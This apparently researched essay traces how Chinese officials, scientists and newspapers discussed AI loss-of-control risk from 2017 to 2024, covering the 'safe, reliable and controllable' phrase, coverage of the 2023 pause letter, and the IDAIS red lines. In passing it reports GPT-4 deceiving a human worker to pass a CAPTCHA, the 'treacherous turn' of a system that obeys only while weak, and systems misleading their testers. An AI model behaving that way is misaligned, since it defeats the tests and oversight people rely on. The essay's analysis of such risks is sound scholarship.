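The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute that Huang later led, issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. Their section on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and calls for strategies to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The principles were published seven years before Xi mentioned loss of control. They placed no duties on companies and did not limit what companies could build.

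Zeng Yi, a computer scientist, was the principles' leading author. He thought that most AI ethics was short-sighted because it put people at the centre. In an interview that Zhu quotes, he said that future systems might become conscious or become moral agents, and that people would then have to change too. The principles therefore call for "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI, an idea that Zhu traces to the Chinese philosophy of harmony.

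This concern for symbiosis led some scholars to a broader claim about culture. Zhu cites Song Bing, who argued that Chinese people are less fearful of AI as a moral agent because Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism do not put people at the centre of the moral world. Zhu thought this claim needed testing. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's findings support that caution, since 39% of the Zhihu posts they studied focused on AI's risks, twice as many as were positive about it.

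In Zhu's sample, even Chinese academics cited the principles less often than a set of governance principles from the science ministry's expert committee, also from 2019, which was the domestic document they cited most.

That same year, the World AI Conference in Shanghai hosted a debate between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In Zhu's account, Musk saw AI as the biggest existential threat to humanity, while Ma wanted people to embrace it. According to Arcesati's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), the country's leaders worried about other long-term dangers: unemployment, changes to social ethics, and harm to stability and national security.

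### An open subject with a small audience

People in China could evidently discuss superintelligence, but few made it their main concern. Mao and Shi-Kupfer grouped fears of AI surpassing people with worries about AI's effect on human nature, and together these made up about 10% of the concerns on WeChat and 9% on Zhihu. WeChat authors wrote more about privacy, bias and responsibility for accidents, while Zhihu users wrote more about jobs. Fears of AI surpassing people were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, so they may have become relatively less common there as AI became more useful.

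Even these figures probably overstate how prominent the subject was in public discussion. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for posts on AI ethics and morality, so their sample came from people already interested in what might go wrong. Earlier research they cite found that social media posts about AI in general mostly followed state media in stressing its economic benefits, with little critical debate.

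Academic interest also came late. Zhu's search found 328 journal articles, 289 of them from 2020 and only three from before 2019. Threats to human agency, including the possibility of a superintelligence, were the third most common issue, after privacy and equality. Only seven of the 262 articles in the final sample had an author from the hard sciences; scientists like Huang and Gao were publishing elsewhere. Sheehan judged that extreme risks were still marginal in Chinese technical and policy debate in 2022.

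None of this rules out private orders to editors. China Digital Times had collected more than 2,700 leaked instructions to the media from 2004 to 2017. Officials had given many of these orally, and others must have gone unrecorded. But the published record is very different from that of the early weeks of SARS. People managed to publish warnings in state newspapers, in a government-backed set of principles and in books from established presses, and the case that the subject was open to discussion rests on these publications.

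Foreigners nevertheless often assumed that the Chinese were not discussing this. Ding called it a "fiction" that China had no discussion of AI ethics, and 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* lists the claim among the common beliefs he disputed.

Later evidence suggests that politics was the more sensitive part of the subject. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese sources on four recent Western essays about advanced AI. The essays appeared to be freely accessible in China, but Chinese summaries often left out their criticism of the Communist Party, most likely because editors censored themselves.

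Zhu found a similar imbalance in the earlier academic articles, which mentioned Google 41 times and Facebook 32 times as examples of AI misuse, but ByteDance, the most frequently cited Chinese company, only eight times. The articles said very little about the Chinese government's systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suspected that scholars were avoiding controversy or that journals were filtering out criticism of domestic cases; scholars could write about superintelligence without criticising anyone in China.

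## "Safe, reliable and controllable": an official phrase and its uses, 2017–2023

While scholars debated superintelligence, Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in much blander terms. From 2017 they called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The phrase could refer to keeping powerful AI under human control, but officials had other reasons to want control.

Besides the three meanings that Arcesati listed for DigiChina (political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology), "controllable" can mean that people command the system itself. A government office buying an AI system might therefore ask four questions:

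- Will it keep to what the party allows people to say?
- Can hackers take it over?
- Could a foreign supplier cut off the chips or software it needs?
- Will it stop when its operators tell it to?

Only the last question concerns loss of control in the full sense. A model that avoids politically sensitive output, is well protected against attacks and runs on Chinese chips might still not stop when ordered to.

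### Origins in network security

Officials used "controllable" to describe computer networks before they applied it to AI. According to the US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016), the government was promoting domestic technology products as "secure and controllable", a label it had defined only ambiguously. In December 2016, Zhao Zeliang of the CAC called for a "secure and controllable" internet and announced a review process for important products from Chinese and foreign companies, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. Regulators wrote in draft rules that the standard was meant to reduce several risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China*.

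Officials at the industry ministry stressed that foreign networks tended not to be "controllable" and that China therefore had to build its own (Brookings, 2021). The word thus already had two meanings, security against attack and independence from foreigners, and neither concerned machines acting on their own.

### The 2017 national plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), promising to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI. Just before this promise, the State Council listed the problems it had in mind: changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It expected these to affect economic security and social stability.

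In this sentence, "controllable" refers to AI's development, meaning the growth of an industry and its effects on society. According to a later passage, officials should keep that development within "safe and controllable" limits, with employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control where it calls for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化). Alienation is a Marxist term for people's own creations coming to dominate them. The State Council did not explain the phrase, and the item takes up half a sentence in a very long document.

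The State Council also told officials to publicise progress in AI through traditional and new media, so that the healthy development of AI would become "a consensus of the whole society". They were to guide public opinion on the challenges as well. The plan gave state media a mainly promotional role, though it did not forbid warnings.

### Xi's 2018 study session

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI, where Gao Wen lectured. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of Xinhua's account, Xi called for work to prevent potential risks, protect national security and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The phrase no longer included the word "development", so the three adjectives now described AI itself.

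The surrounding text gives little support for reading this as a move towards the safety of AI systems. Xi had just recommended AI for education, health care, government and public security, and he next asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues. Xinhua gave no details of Gao's lecture that might settle the question.

Xi discussed foreign suppliers in a different passage, saying that core technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". Newspaper readers could easily confuse the two ideas. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reported that China must "develop, control and use" AI to secure its future, which makes control a matter of national strength. Sheehan also thought that the leaders' use of the phrase in these years referred to national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems. Xi's reference to national security fits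 that reading, though it doesn't identify a particular threat.

Xi used the same three adjectives again in April 2025. Contributors from Concordia AI translated *anquan* as "safe" for DigiChina, whereas the 2018 translation has "secure", so an English reader might wrongly conclude that Xi had shifted his emphasis from security to safety.

### How an expert committee redefined "controllable"

The more technical meaning came from an expert committee set up by the office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan. In June 2019 the committee issued *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese academics would cite more often than the Beijing AI Principles. The principles repeat the official phrase in the opening paragraph, then apply "controllable" to AI systems: developers should make systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that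 people can eventually audit, supervise, trace and trust them.

This version treats controllability as a system property that developers can improve. In its last principle, the committee also asked for continuous research on the potential risks of "more advanced" future AI. It did not name superintelligence, although the Beijing AI Principles had done so a few weeks earlier.

In September 2021 the same committee issued *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the clause on human control that Xi later used. The clause, under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or halt a system at any time. It then requires that AI be "always under human control".

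The right to halt a system comes closest to the fourth meaning of "controllable", human command of the machine. But the other rights also cover ordinary consumer choices, such as turning off a shopping app's recommendations. The committee assumed that a system would stop when told to. Elsewhere it asked suppliers to prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system, but it did not discuss what to do if the system resisted. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from Georgetown University, points out that the norms also name no penalties or means of enforcement.

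The committee presented the norms as a way of implementing the 2017 plan and adding detail to its own 2019 principles. This is the best example of the official phrase allowing experts to go beyond what the leadership had asked for. In four years the experts had moved from the controllable development of an industry to a person's right to switch off a machine, and they could describe each step as carrying out existing policy. The leadership had approved the word "controllable" but had not asked, either in the plan or in Xinhua's account of the study session, for a right to halt AI systems.

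The norms also encourage people to discuss AI ethics without understating or exaggerating the risks. A scientist could cite this to justify discussing those risks, while a cautious editor could use the warning about exaggeration to reject an article on human extinction.

The committee's wording remained in use. In April 2026, ten government departments made "controllability and trustworthiness" one focus of AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

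### The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

In October 2023, Xi presented the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a set of proposals addressed to other countries. It calls on countries to keep improving the "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" of AI technology. The initiative added fairness to the list and replaced the earlier "ensure" with "keep improving", which makes control a matter of degree.

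A separate, stricter clause requires developers to ensure that AI stays "always under human control". The Chinese wording is identical to that in the 2021 norms. The same sentence calls for technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, four terms that appear in the same order in the 2019 principles. Xi's initiative evidently draws on the expert committee's texts.

The initiative drops the right to halt a system. The norms had placed human control next to the rights of users, but the initiative makes it a duty of developers, along with making AI more explainable and predictable. It doesn't specify how developers should keep control or what should happen if they fail.

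The initiative's other clauses help clarify what "human control" means. One opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system, which covers political control. Another opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to cut AI supply chains, an obvious reference to American chip restrictions. Since those concerns have their own clauses, the clause on human control most likely refers to control of the AI systems themselves.

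Sheehan saw the initiative as the point at which the top leadership endorsed the committee's principle. New models and foreign warnings may explain why the leadership wanted a statement on human control in 2023, but the wording came from Chinese experts on the committee, who had written the principle more than a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Did the phrase help anyone write about loss of control?

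In March 2019, five months after the Politburo session, the Chinese Academy of Engineering started a project on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) AI. Its researchers published a group of articles in the same 2021 journal issue, all under the project's title but about very different concerns.

*Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Gao Lei et al., 2021) warns that dependence on foreign chip design tools and manufacturers increases the "uncontrollability" of the supply chain, meaning China's lack of control over foreign suppliers. It describes Chinese chip manufacturing as still two generations behind and the machines that print circuits onto chips as an important weakness. Its solution is for Chinese companies to supply the whole domestic market.

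In *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu Shiqiang and Wang Yongheng (2021) treated AI as both a tool for controlling information and a thing to be controlled. They defined content security partly as ensuring that material meets political, legal and moral requirements. They noted that Baidu, the search company, had used AI to find more than 51 billion harmful items in 2020. They also proposed building a large-scale simulation of society to rehearse attacks on public opinion and defences against them.

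The paper on catastrophic risk by Gao Wen and colleagues came out of the same project. Besides the dangers of self-improvement, it covered what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", when a system that obeyed people while it was weak may stop obeying because it has become more capable than they are. Gao and colleagues cited Bostrom's book for the argument and concluded that people could not infer a system's later reliability from its behaviour in early tests. This is a serious problem for any safety policy that depends on testing, and official texts of the time did not mention it. The official phrase does not appear in the paper, which uses "controllable" in its policy sense only in the title of the project that funded the work.

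A companion article, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021), did cite official wording, listing "safe and controllable" among the eight principles of 2019. It also discussed who has control when people and machines share it, and described crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance systems and an airliner whose pilots could not take control back from faulty automation. These were real losses of control, though the machines were malfunctioning and had no aims of their own.

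Liu, Yang and Gao's argument about control did not depend on their citation of the official principles. They described the accidents first and mentioned the principles later, in a survey of government policy. They evidently did not think that official wording had created enough discussion. They asked for enough "social space for speech" to let experts, engineers, investors and ordinary people express their views, so that ethical rules would not rest on mistaken estimates of risk.

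Other researchers raised severe risks without relying on the phrase. Wang Yanyu, who researches the history and strategy of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *Research on Artificial Intelligence Risk* (2020) in an engineering studies journal, and its abstract does not use the phrase. He argued that existing governance would largely fail to contain future risks, including those from AI with human-level abilities. He blamed weak ethical constraints, companies' failure to regulate themselves, and the idea that innovation has no forbidden zones. His last criticism goes against the spirit of Xi's 2018 speech, in which Xi urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI.

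Writers had not needed the phrase earlier either. Jiang Xiaoyuan warned about loss of control in a Shanghai newspaper in 2015, two years before the State Council published its plan. The official vocabulary in the engineering academy's articles seems mostly decorative, although it may have helped the researchers get money. A project title about *anquan* and controllability was broad enough to cover funded work on chips, censorship and catastrophic risk together. Gao Wen's position may have mattered more than the vocabulary. He co-wrote both of the project's articles on people losing control of machines, so they are weak evidence of what a less prominent researcher could have published.

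## How Chinese media covered the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023

Gao Wen and his co-authors published their 2021 warning in an engineering journal, where few people outside the field would have seen it. In 2023 two short texts from abroad brought the same subject into general newspapers. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which went online on 29 March, called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories warned that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. The second text, released on 30 May, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

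Chinese newspapers attacked the pause letter the day after it appeared, and within a week one of them had also printed a call to adopt the letter's proposal. China's leaders had made no public comment on the letter by then.

### Coverage of the letter in its first two weeks

The business site Chuangtoutiao had posted a Chinese translation of the pause letter by 10:21 on 30 March, so Chinese readers could judge the letter for themselves almost at once. The translation was rough, and in one place it used the word for secret information gathered by spies to translate "intelligence", but it included the letter's question about whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

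The state newspaper *China Daily* responded that afternoon with Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023). Within the hour, the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, published *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). Both reports relied on Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who thought Chinese models were too far behind GPT-4 for the risks to matter yet.

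Liu told readers only that the letter cited "potential risks to society". The Global Times report was more hostile. In it, Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher, said that nobody should call a halt to technology. But the report also told readers what the signatories feared, quoting the letter's question about non-human minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

China Daily (2023) also collected reactions from the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Du Lan of the speech technology company iFlytek opposed a pause and said nobody could stop or reverse a technology once it had advanced. She also used official vocabulary, calling for AI that was "safe, controllable" and beneficial. Shen Dou of the search company Baidu, which had just launched a rival to ChatGPT, advised Chinese companies to act quickly rather than think too much.

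Most of these people had products to sell. None of the three reports quoted an official on the letter. The Global Times came closest, noting that the science ministry had promised strong support for AI in February, a month before the letter was published.

Other writers were more worried. That same week, Lu's *Shanghai Daily* column *'Good swimmers are more likely to drown'* described a test in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. Lu advised readers to be cautious and prepare for the worst. But when Lu asked the sociologist Gu Jun whether China should suspend AI development, Gu thought it might be too early to say, since the country still had to improve its algorithms, computing power and data.

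On 2 April CGTN, the foreign-language state broadcaster, published *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), a Reuters story about four researchers who objected to how the letter had used their work. The next day China Daily published the opposite view in *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). This short, unsigned opinion piece said it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, and called this the only way to stop high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. On the website, editors put it under a photograph whose caption reported that leading Chinese companies opposed a pause.

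*China Daily* therefore printed both positions within four days. The opinion piece shows that editors at a state newspaper thought they could publish an outright call to pause, with loss of control as the reason. It is not evidence that anyone senior favoured a pause, because *China Daily* credited it to *Beijing News*, a Chinese-language daily, and an unsigned item from another paper has far less authority than a *People's Daily* editorial.

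*Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, was almost as direct on 13 April. In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training new systems, and replied that the point had come. Gong said the letter was imperfect but correct in spirit, and asked for laws before it was too late.

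Most of these articles were in English, so they may have been meant partly to make China look responsible to foreigners. That would not explain why other articles in English attacked the letter. Some coverage in Chinese was also sympathetic. About ten days after the letter appeared, Cao presented both sides in *An Open Letter Sets Off the Tech World* (2023), a report for the Chinese edition of *Global Times*.

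Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that a pause would let science develop at a pace people could manage. Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, thought the warning necessary and compared the task to agreeing on nuclear non-proliferation. Xie Minxi, the founder of Concordia AI, said that preventing risk had to come first when the risk was severe, and called for stronger "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), an official term for preparing for the worst. He applied the term to AI about three weeks before the Politburo commented on AI risk in April 2023.

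Cao also quoted people who disagreed. Zou Rongjin, who ran an AI college in Nanjing, compared limiting AI to inventing the car and then ordering everyone back to horse-drawn carriages. Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, considered human-level AI almost inevitable. He proposed confining such systems to limited settings, then giving them more freedom as people came to trust them. This approach depends on early good behaviour predicting later good behaviour, an assumption that Gao Wen's paper had rejected. Much of the rest of the article was about political bias, invented references and faked photographs.

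Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy used the dispute to teach English terms. In its bilingual bulletin of 7 April, the center explained "moratorium" and "capability overhang" (abilities that a system has but its makers have not yet discovered) and gave superintelligent AI as an example of a risk to humanity's existence. It wrote in the introduction that quick government action was unlikely.

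The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that some Chinese experts had signed the letter, though they did not all want the same thing. A signatory surnamed Cai thought people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew their imagination, and warned that they could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its compassion for humans. Another, surnamed Zhang, disagreed with parts of the letter and wanted companies to coordinate their work. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted time to decide how students should use ChatGPT.

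### The April survey

Zeng Yi, lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, also signed the pause letter. In the week after it appeared, he and three colleagues surveyed Chinese opinion on it with an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people from most of China's provinces had completed by 4 April. They published the results through the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). The center ran the survey jointly with the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng also directed.

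| Response to the call for a pause | Share of the 566 |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% |

Zeng and his colleagues did not explain the remaining 7%. The first two rows add up to 187 people (33.04%) in favour of some kind of pause, about as many as the 173 who opposed one. People who thought a pause would not work could have supported or opposed the idea, since a person can favour a pause and still doubt that laboratories would comply.

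Supporters of the pause wrote that they were concerned about opaque models, unemployment and lack of control, and some feared that AI would enslave or destroy humanity. Opponents mostly argued that the benefits outweighed the risks or that a real stop was impossible. One group opposed the pause because they thought large models were overrated, and some of them did not want the state to favour such models when investing.

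The survey also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in services to society. Overall, 90.81% of respondents said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. Zeng and his colleagues saw this as a consensus on the solution. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the question did not specify what the framework would require. They could have been thinking of tests for dangerous abilities, protection of personal data or censorship.

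About 86% of the respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society, so at least 19% of the sample must have both held that view and supported a pause.

The results by profession need more caution because some of the groups may have been small. Among people working on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause and 81.43% supported a mandatory framework, which is consistent with a group of only 70 people. All the psychologists and cognitive scientists supported the framework, but there may have been only 17 of them.

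The survey does not show that a third of Chinese people wanted a pause. Zeng and his colleagues did not say how they found their respondents, 85% of whom had already used products based on large models, though ChatGPT was not available in China at the time. People who had heard of a week-old foreign letter, or who followed Zeng's work, were probably much more likely than others to take part. The survey is better evidence that the executives at Boao did not speak for everyone in the field, and that a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences could ask strangers about halting AI and publish the answers.

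### The Politburo on general AI, and why Zeng signed

The leadership's first relevant statement came on 28 April, a month after the letter, when the published summary of the Politburo's regular meeting on the economy included one sentence on AI. As translated in Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023), the Politburo attached importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", building an environment for innovation, and "risk prevention".

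The Chinese term for general AI (通用人工智能) can mean artificial general intelligence, the human-level system that Gao Wen had written about, or a general-purpose system such as a chatbot. Heide, who wrote for the British research group GovAI, noted that the state-run *Economic Daily* defined it as AI that is universal, autonomous, creative and able to learn. That definition is closer to the first sense, but the Politburo may not have used the term in the same way.

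The Politburo summary did not identify the risks either. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, this was the first Politburo statement to mention artificial general intelligence. The article also cited You Chuanman, a regulation scholar in Shenzhen, who thought the regulators' difficulty was essentially about content. On 11 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before release.

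The Politburo wanted more of the development that the letter had asked laboratories to pause, whatever the risks. In the following weeks, Beijing's city government published plans to subsidise computing power and find more training data. It also showed interest in research on "intent alignment", or making a model do what people mean, which is close to the problem that worried the letter's signatories. Heide considered this notable, though it was a small part of plans written mainly to promote AI.

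On 12 May, two weeks after the Politburo meeting, *Wenhui Bao* devoted a page to the letter. It included an interview in which reporter Shen Qiusha asked Zeng why he had signed.

Zeng's main reason for supporting the pause was that generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would prevent harm, and he thought they were experimenting too early and too aggressively. He did not think a six-month pause would be long enough to understand the risks and guard against them, but it would be better than no preparation. He also thought AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

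Zeng regarded current AI as a tool that only seemed intelligent, and he worried that people were handing decisions to something that could not understand them or take responsibility. His case for pausing therefore did not depend on superintelligence. He wanted people to keep the right not to use AI. The 2021 ethical norms had included a similar right, and Zeng was a member of the national committee that issued them, so the newspaper was interviewing a government adviser.

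The accompanying feature went further in places. The editor asked in a note whether humanity might become a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. Shen reported fears that AI was already out of control and explained that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hinton had called the threat serious and fairly close, but he thought it naive to think AI could be stopped.

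Shen printed the letter's questions about minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation, but told readers that the signatories were not worried about AI surpassing human intelligence. She wrote that their real fear was that AI would dissolve the meaning of human existence and the relations between people. The questions she had printed hardly support this reading. The Chinese experts she quoted moved the discussion further towards familiar problems, such as fraud with cloned voices. Liang Zheng, who had called the letter's warning necessary in April, now compared AI regulation to fitting cars with brakes and later airbags, though he admitted that this time the technology was moving very fast.

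Shen named Hinton, the letter and the CAC's draft rules, but the page did not mention the Politburo or its new sentence on general AI and risk. That sentence would have been an obvious quotation if she or her editors had needed political cover.

### The extinction statement and the National Security Commission

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence statement. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese signatories included Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who led an AI research institute at Tsinghua.

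The same day, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the party body that coordinates security policy. The main public account covered national security threats in general, as the title of CGTN's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) indicates. One sentence concerned AI. In the Associated Press version printed by the Macau Daily Times, the commission wanted to protect political security and to improve the "security governance" of AI and of data on the internet.

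The Associated Press observed that the meeting had followed the scientists' warning, but the timing makes it unlikely that the meeting was China's response. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, the meeting took place in the afternoon in Beijing, when it was still night or early morning on the American east coast. Officials would have prepared the agenda well before that. The commission might have known about the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, but the account mentions neither.

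The meaning of this sentence also depends on how *anquan* is translated. Heide quoted Xi as asking for better "AI safety governance", while the Associated Press used "security governance". "Security" is probably the better translation, because the preceding clause is about political security, which in party language mainly means the party's hold on power, and the clause that mentions AI also covers internet data. Leaders worried about false news and leaked data could have approved the same sentence without considering that a system might escape human control. Xi also told security officials to apply "bottom-line thinking", the expression Xie had used about AI in April, but Xi was speaking about national security as a whole.

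On 4 June the English edition of *Global Times* published an essay by Zeng on the extinction statement, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also posted. Zeng described two ways AI might end humanity. In the long term, a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and compete with them for resources. He considered it a more pressing danger that a system with no real understanding could make an error that threatened human survival. The system would not recognise the error because it did not know what life and death were, and people might not notice in time. Such a system could also exploit human hostility and prejudice.

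The second argument is unusual because it attributes the danger to a machine's lack of intelligence. Its weakness is that a system that cannot understand anything can do fatal damage only if people connect it to something powerful, such as weapons, so the remedy could be ordinary caution about where to use it. Zeng went further, asking for extreme stress tests and a global AI safety committee open to every country.

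He presented both the letter and the statement as attempts to find a path to "steady and healthy development", not to impede AI. That description fits poorly with the letter's title, which begins with the word "pause", and the essay did not repeat his argument for a six-month pause. He may sincerely have believed that a pause would help AI in the long run. It was also a safer way to make the point in a party-owned newspaper, five weeks after the Politburo had called for general AI.

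On 18 July Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI, which Britain had called. He repeated that both present and future AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. He suggested that the council set up a working group on AI's near-term and long-term dangers to peace. At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people should be able to halt AI at critical moments. Zhang spoke as a diplomat, but he was publicly discussing human control three months before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

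### *Global Times* on extinction and disaster

The Chinese edition of *Global Times* had explained the extinction argument to its readers in detail a few days earlier. *Taming AI, Countering Technological Risk with Technology* (Chen and Yi, 2023) began with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. If armies gave such decisions to AI, a similar error might start a nuclear war.

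Chen and Yi then discussed machines pursuing the wrong goal, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask an AI system to solve global warming and it decides that the best method is to eliminate people. Anthony Aguirre, an American cosmologist, warned that people might one day find that they could neither control the machines running society nor switch them off. Chen and Yi also summarised Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion.

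All of these warnings came from foreigners, and the Chinese experts in the article were calmer. Li Xiaodong of Tsinghua accepted that AI could end humanity but saw no need to exaggerate the risk at this stage. Pan Helin of Zhejiang University called the end of humanity far too distant and said society had never stopped technological progress. Li Zheng, who worked at a government-linked institute for international relations, took the danger more seriously. He said people had to keep AI controllable and not let it evolve by itself, and that the whole world should regulate research with dangerous tendencies.

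Editors could have divided the roles this way without being instructed to, if they wanted a balanced article and matched famous foreign pessimists with whichever Chinese experts were available. But Chen and Yi could also have quoted Zeng, whose essay had appeared in the English edition in June. Readers would not have learned from the Chinese article that a prominent Chinese scientist considered extinction a real possibility.

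In August the newspaper used similar language to introduce an article about more routine security problems. In an editor's note to Ma's *Industry Leaders on "Digital Security" in the Age of AI* (2023), it warned that generative AI could bring devastating disaster to human society if it got out of control (*shikong*). The article reported on an internet security conference where speakers discussed data leaks, false medical advice and tricks for getting forbidden answers from ChatGPT, problems that security companies could sell products to address. Zhou Hongyi now said that AI had brought more security problems than expected, and proposed using small models to filter what users asked of larger ones.

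### The Bletchley Declaration and the order of events

In November 2023 China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk. The declaration was far more explicit than either of the spring meetings or Xi's initiative two weeks earlier.

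Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at the summit, so the declaration was a government commitment rather than a leadership statement. Its wording was a compromise among many governments. By signing, China showed that it could accept references to catastrophic harm and loss of control, but it might not have chosen those words itself.

All the newspaper coverage of the pause letter described above, apart from the *Wenhui Bao* page, came before the Politburo's April remark, so that remark cannot have started the discussion in 2023. Each wave of articles followed an outside event: the letter, then Hinton's departure from Google, then the extinction statement. The leaders may have been responding to some of the same things, since ChatGPT had given them a reason to think about both opportunities and risks. This pattern fits a common cause better than it fits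 newspapers taking their cue from the leaders, although a handful of articles can't show whether total coverage rose after April. There is also no public sign that the letter itself influenced the Politburo.

The leadership could still have affected what people argued for. The clearest endorsements of a pause, in *China Daily* and *Science and Technology Daily*, appeared before 28 April, and Zeng's interview in May was the last of these articles to defend one. From June, articles discussed extinction more boldly but no longer called for a pause. Editors may have noticed that the Politburo wanted general AI, but they may just as well have lost interest in a proposal that American laboratories had ignored.

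## 2024: the Third Plenum decision and the first AI safety framework

In 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists backed a proposal for governments to agree on things that AI systems must never do, and to make developers prove that their systems would not do them. This differed from the previous year's proposal for a six-month pause. That summer, China's leaders included AI safety in the Third Plenum decision, one of their most authoritative documents, and a standards committee described what losing control of AI might look like.

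### Red lines in Beijing

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and foreign experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that had begun in Britain the previous October. One of the hosts was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had issued the Beijing AI Principles five years earlier. The participants produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed five limits:

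- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people expressly agree and help.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
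- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The last limit addresses a problem that Gao Wen and colleagues had raised in 2021, since a system that can deceive its testers may pass every test. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to supply experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its regulations met common standards, which an international audit would check. A developer who could not provide the evidence would in effect have to stop, although the statement does not use the word "pause".

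Twenty-four people signed, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. They included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, probably China's most respected computer scientist; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Zhang Peng of the start-up Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had not previously expressed much concern about such risks, but they signed too, without committing their companies to anything.

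On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials and had an interest in reporting a warm welcome. But the language of red lines was already acceptable, as Premier Li Qiang had told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that human control over AI was a red line.

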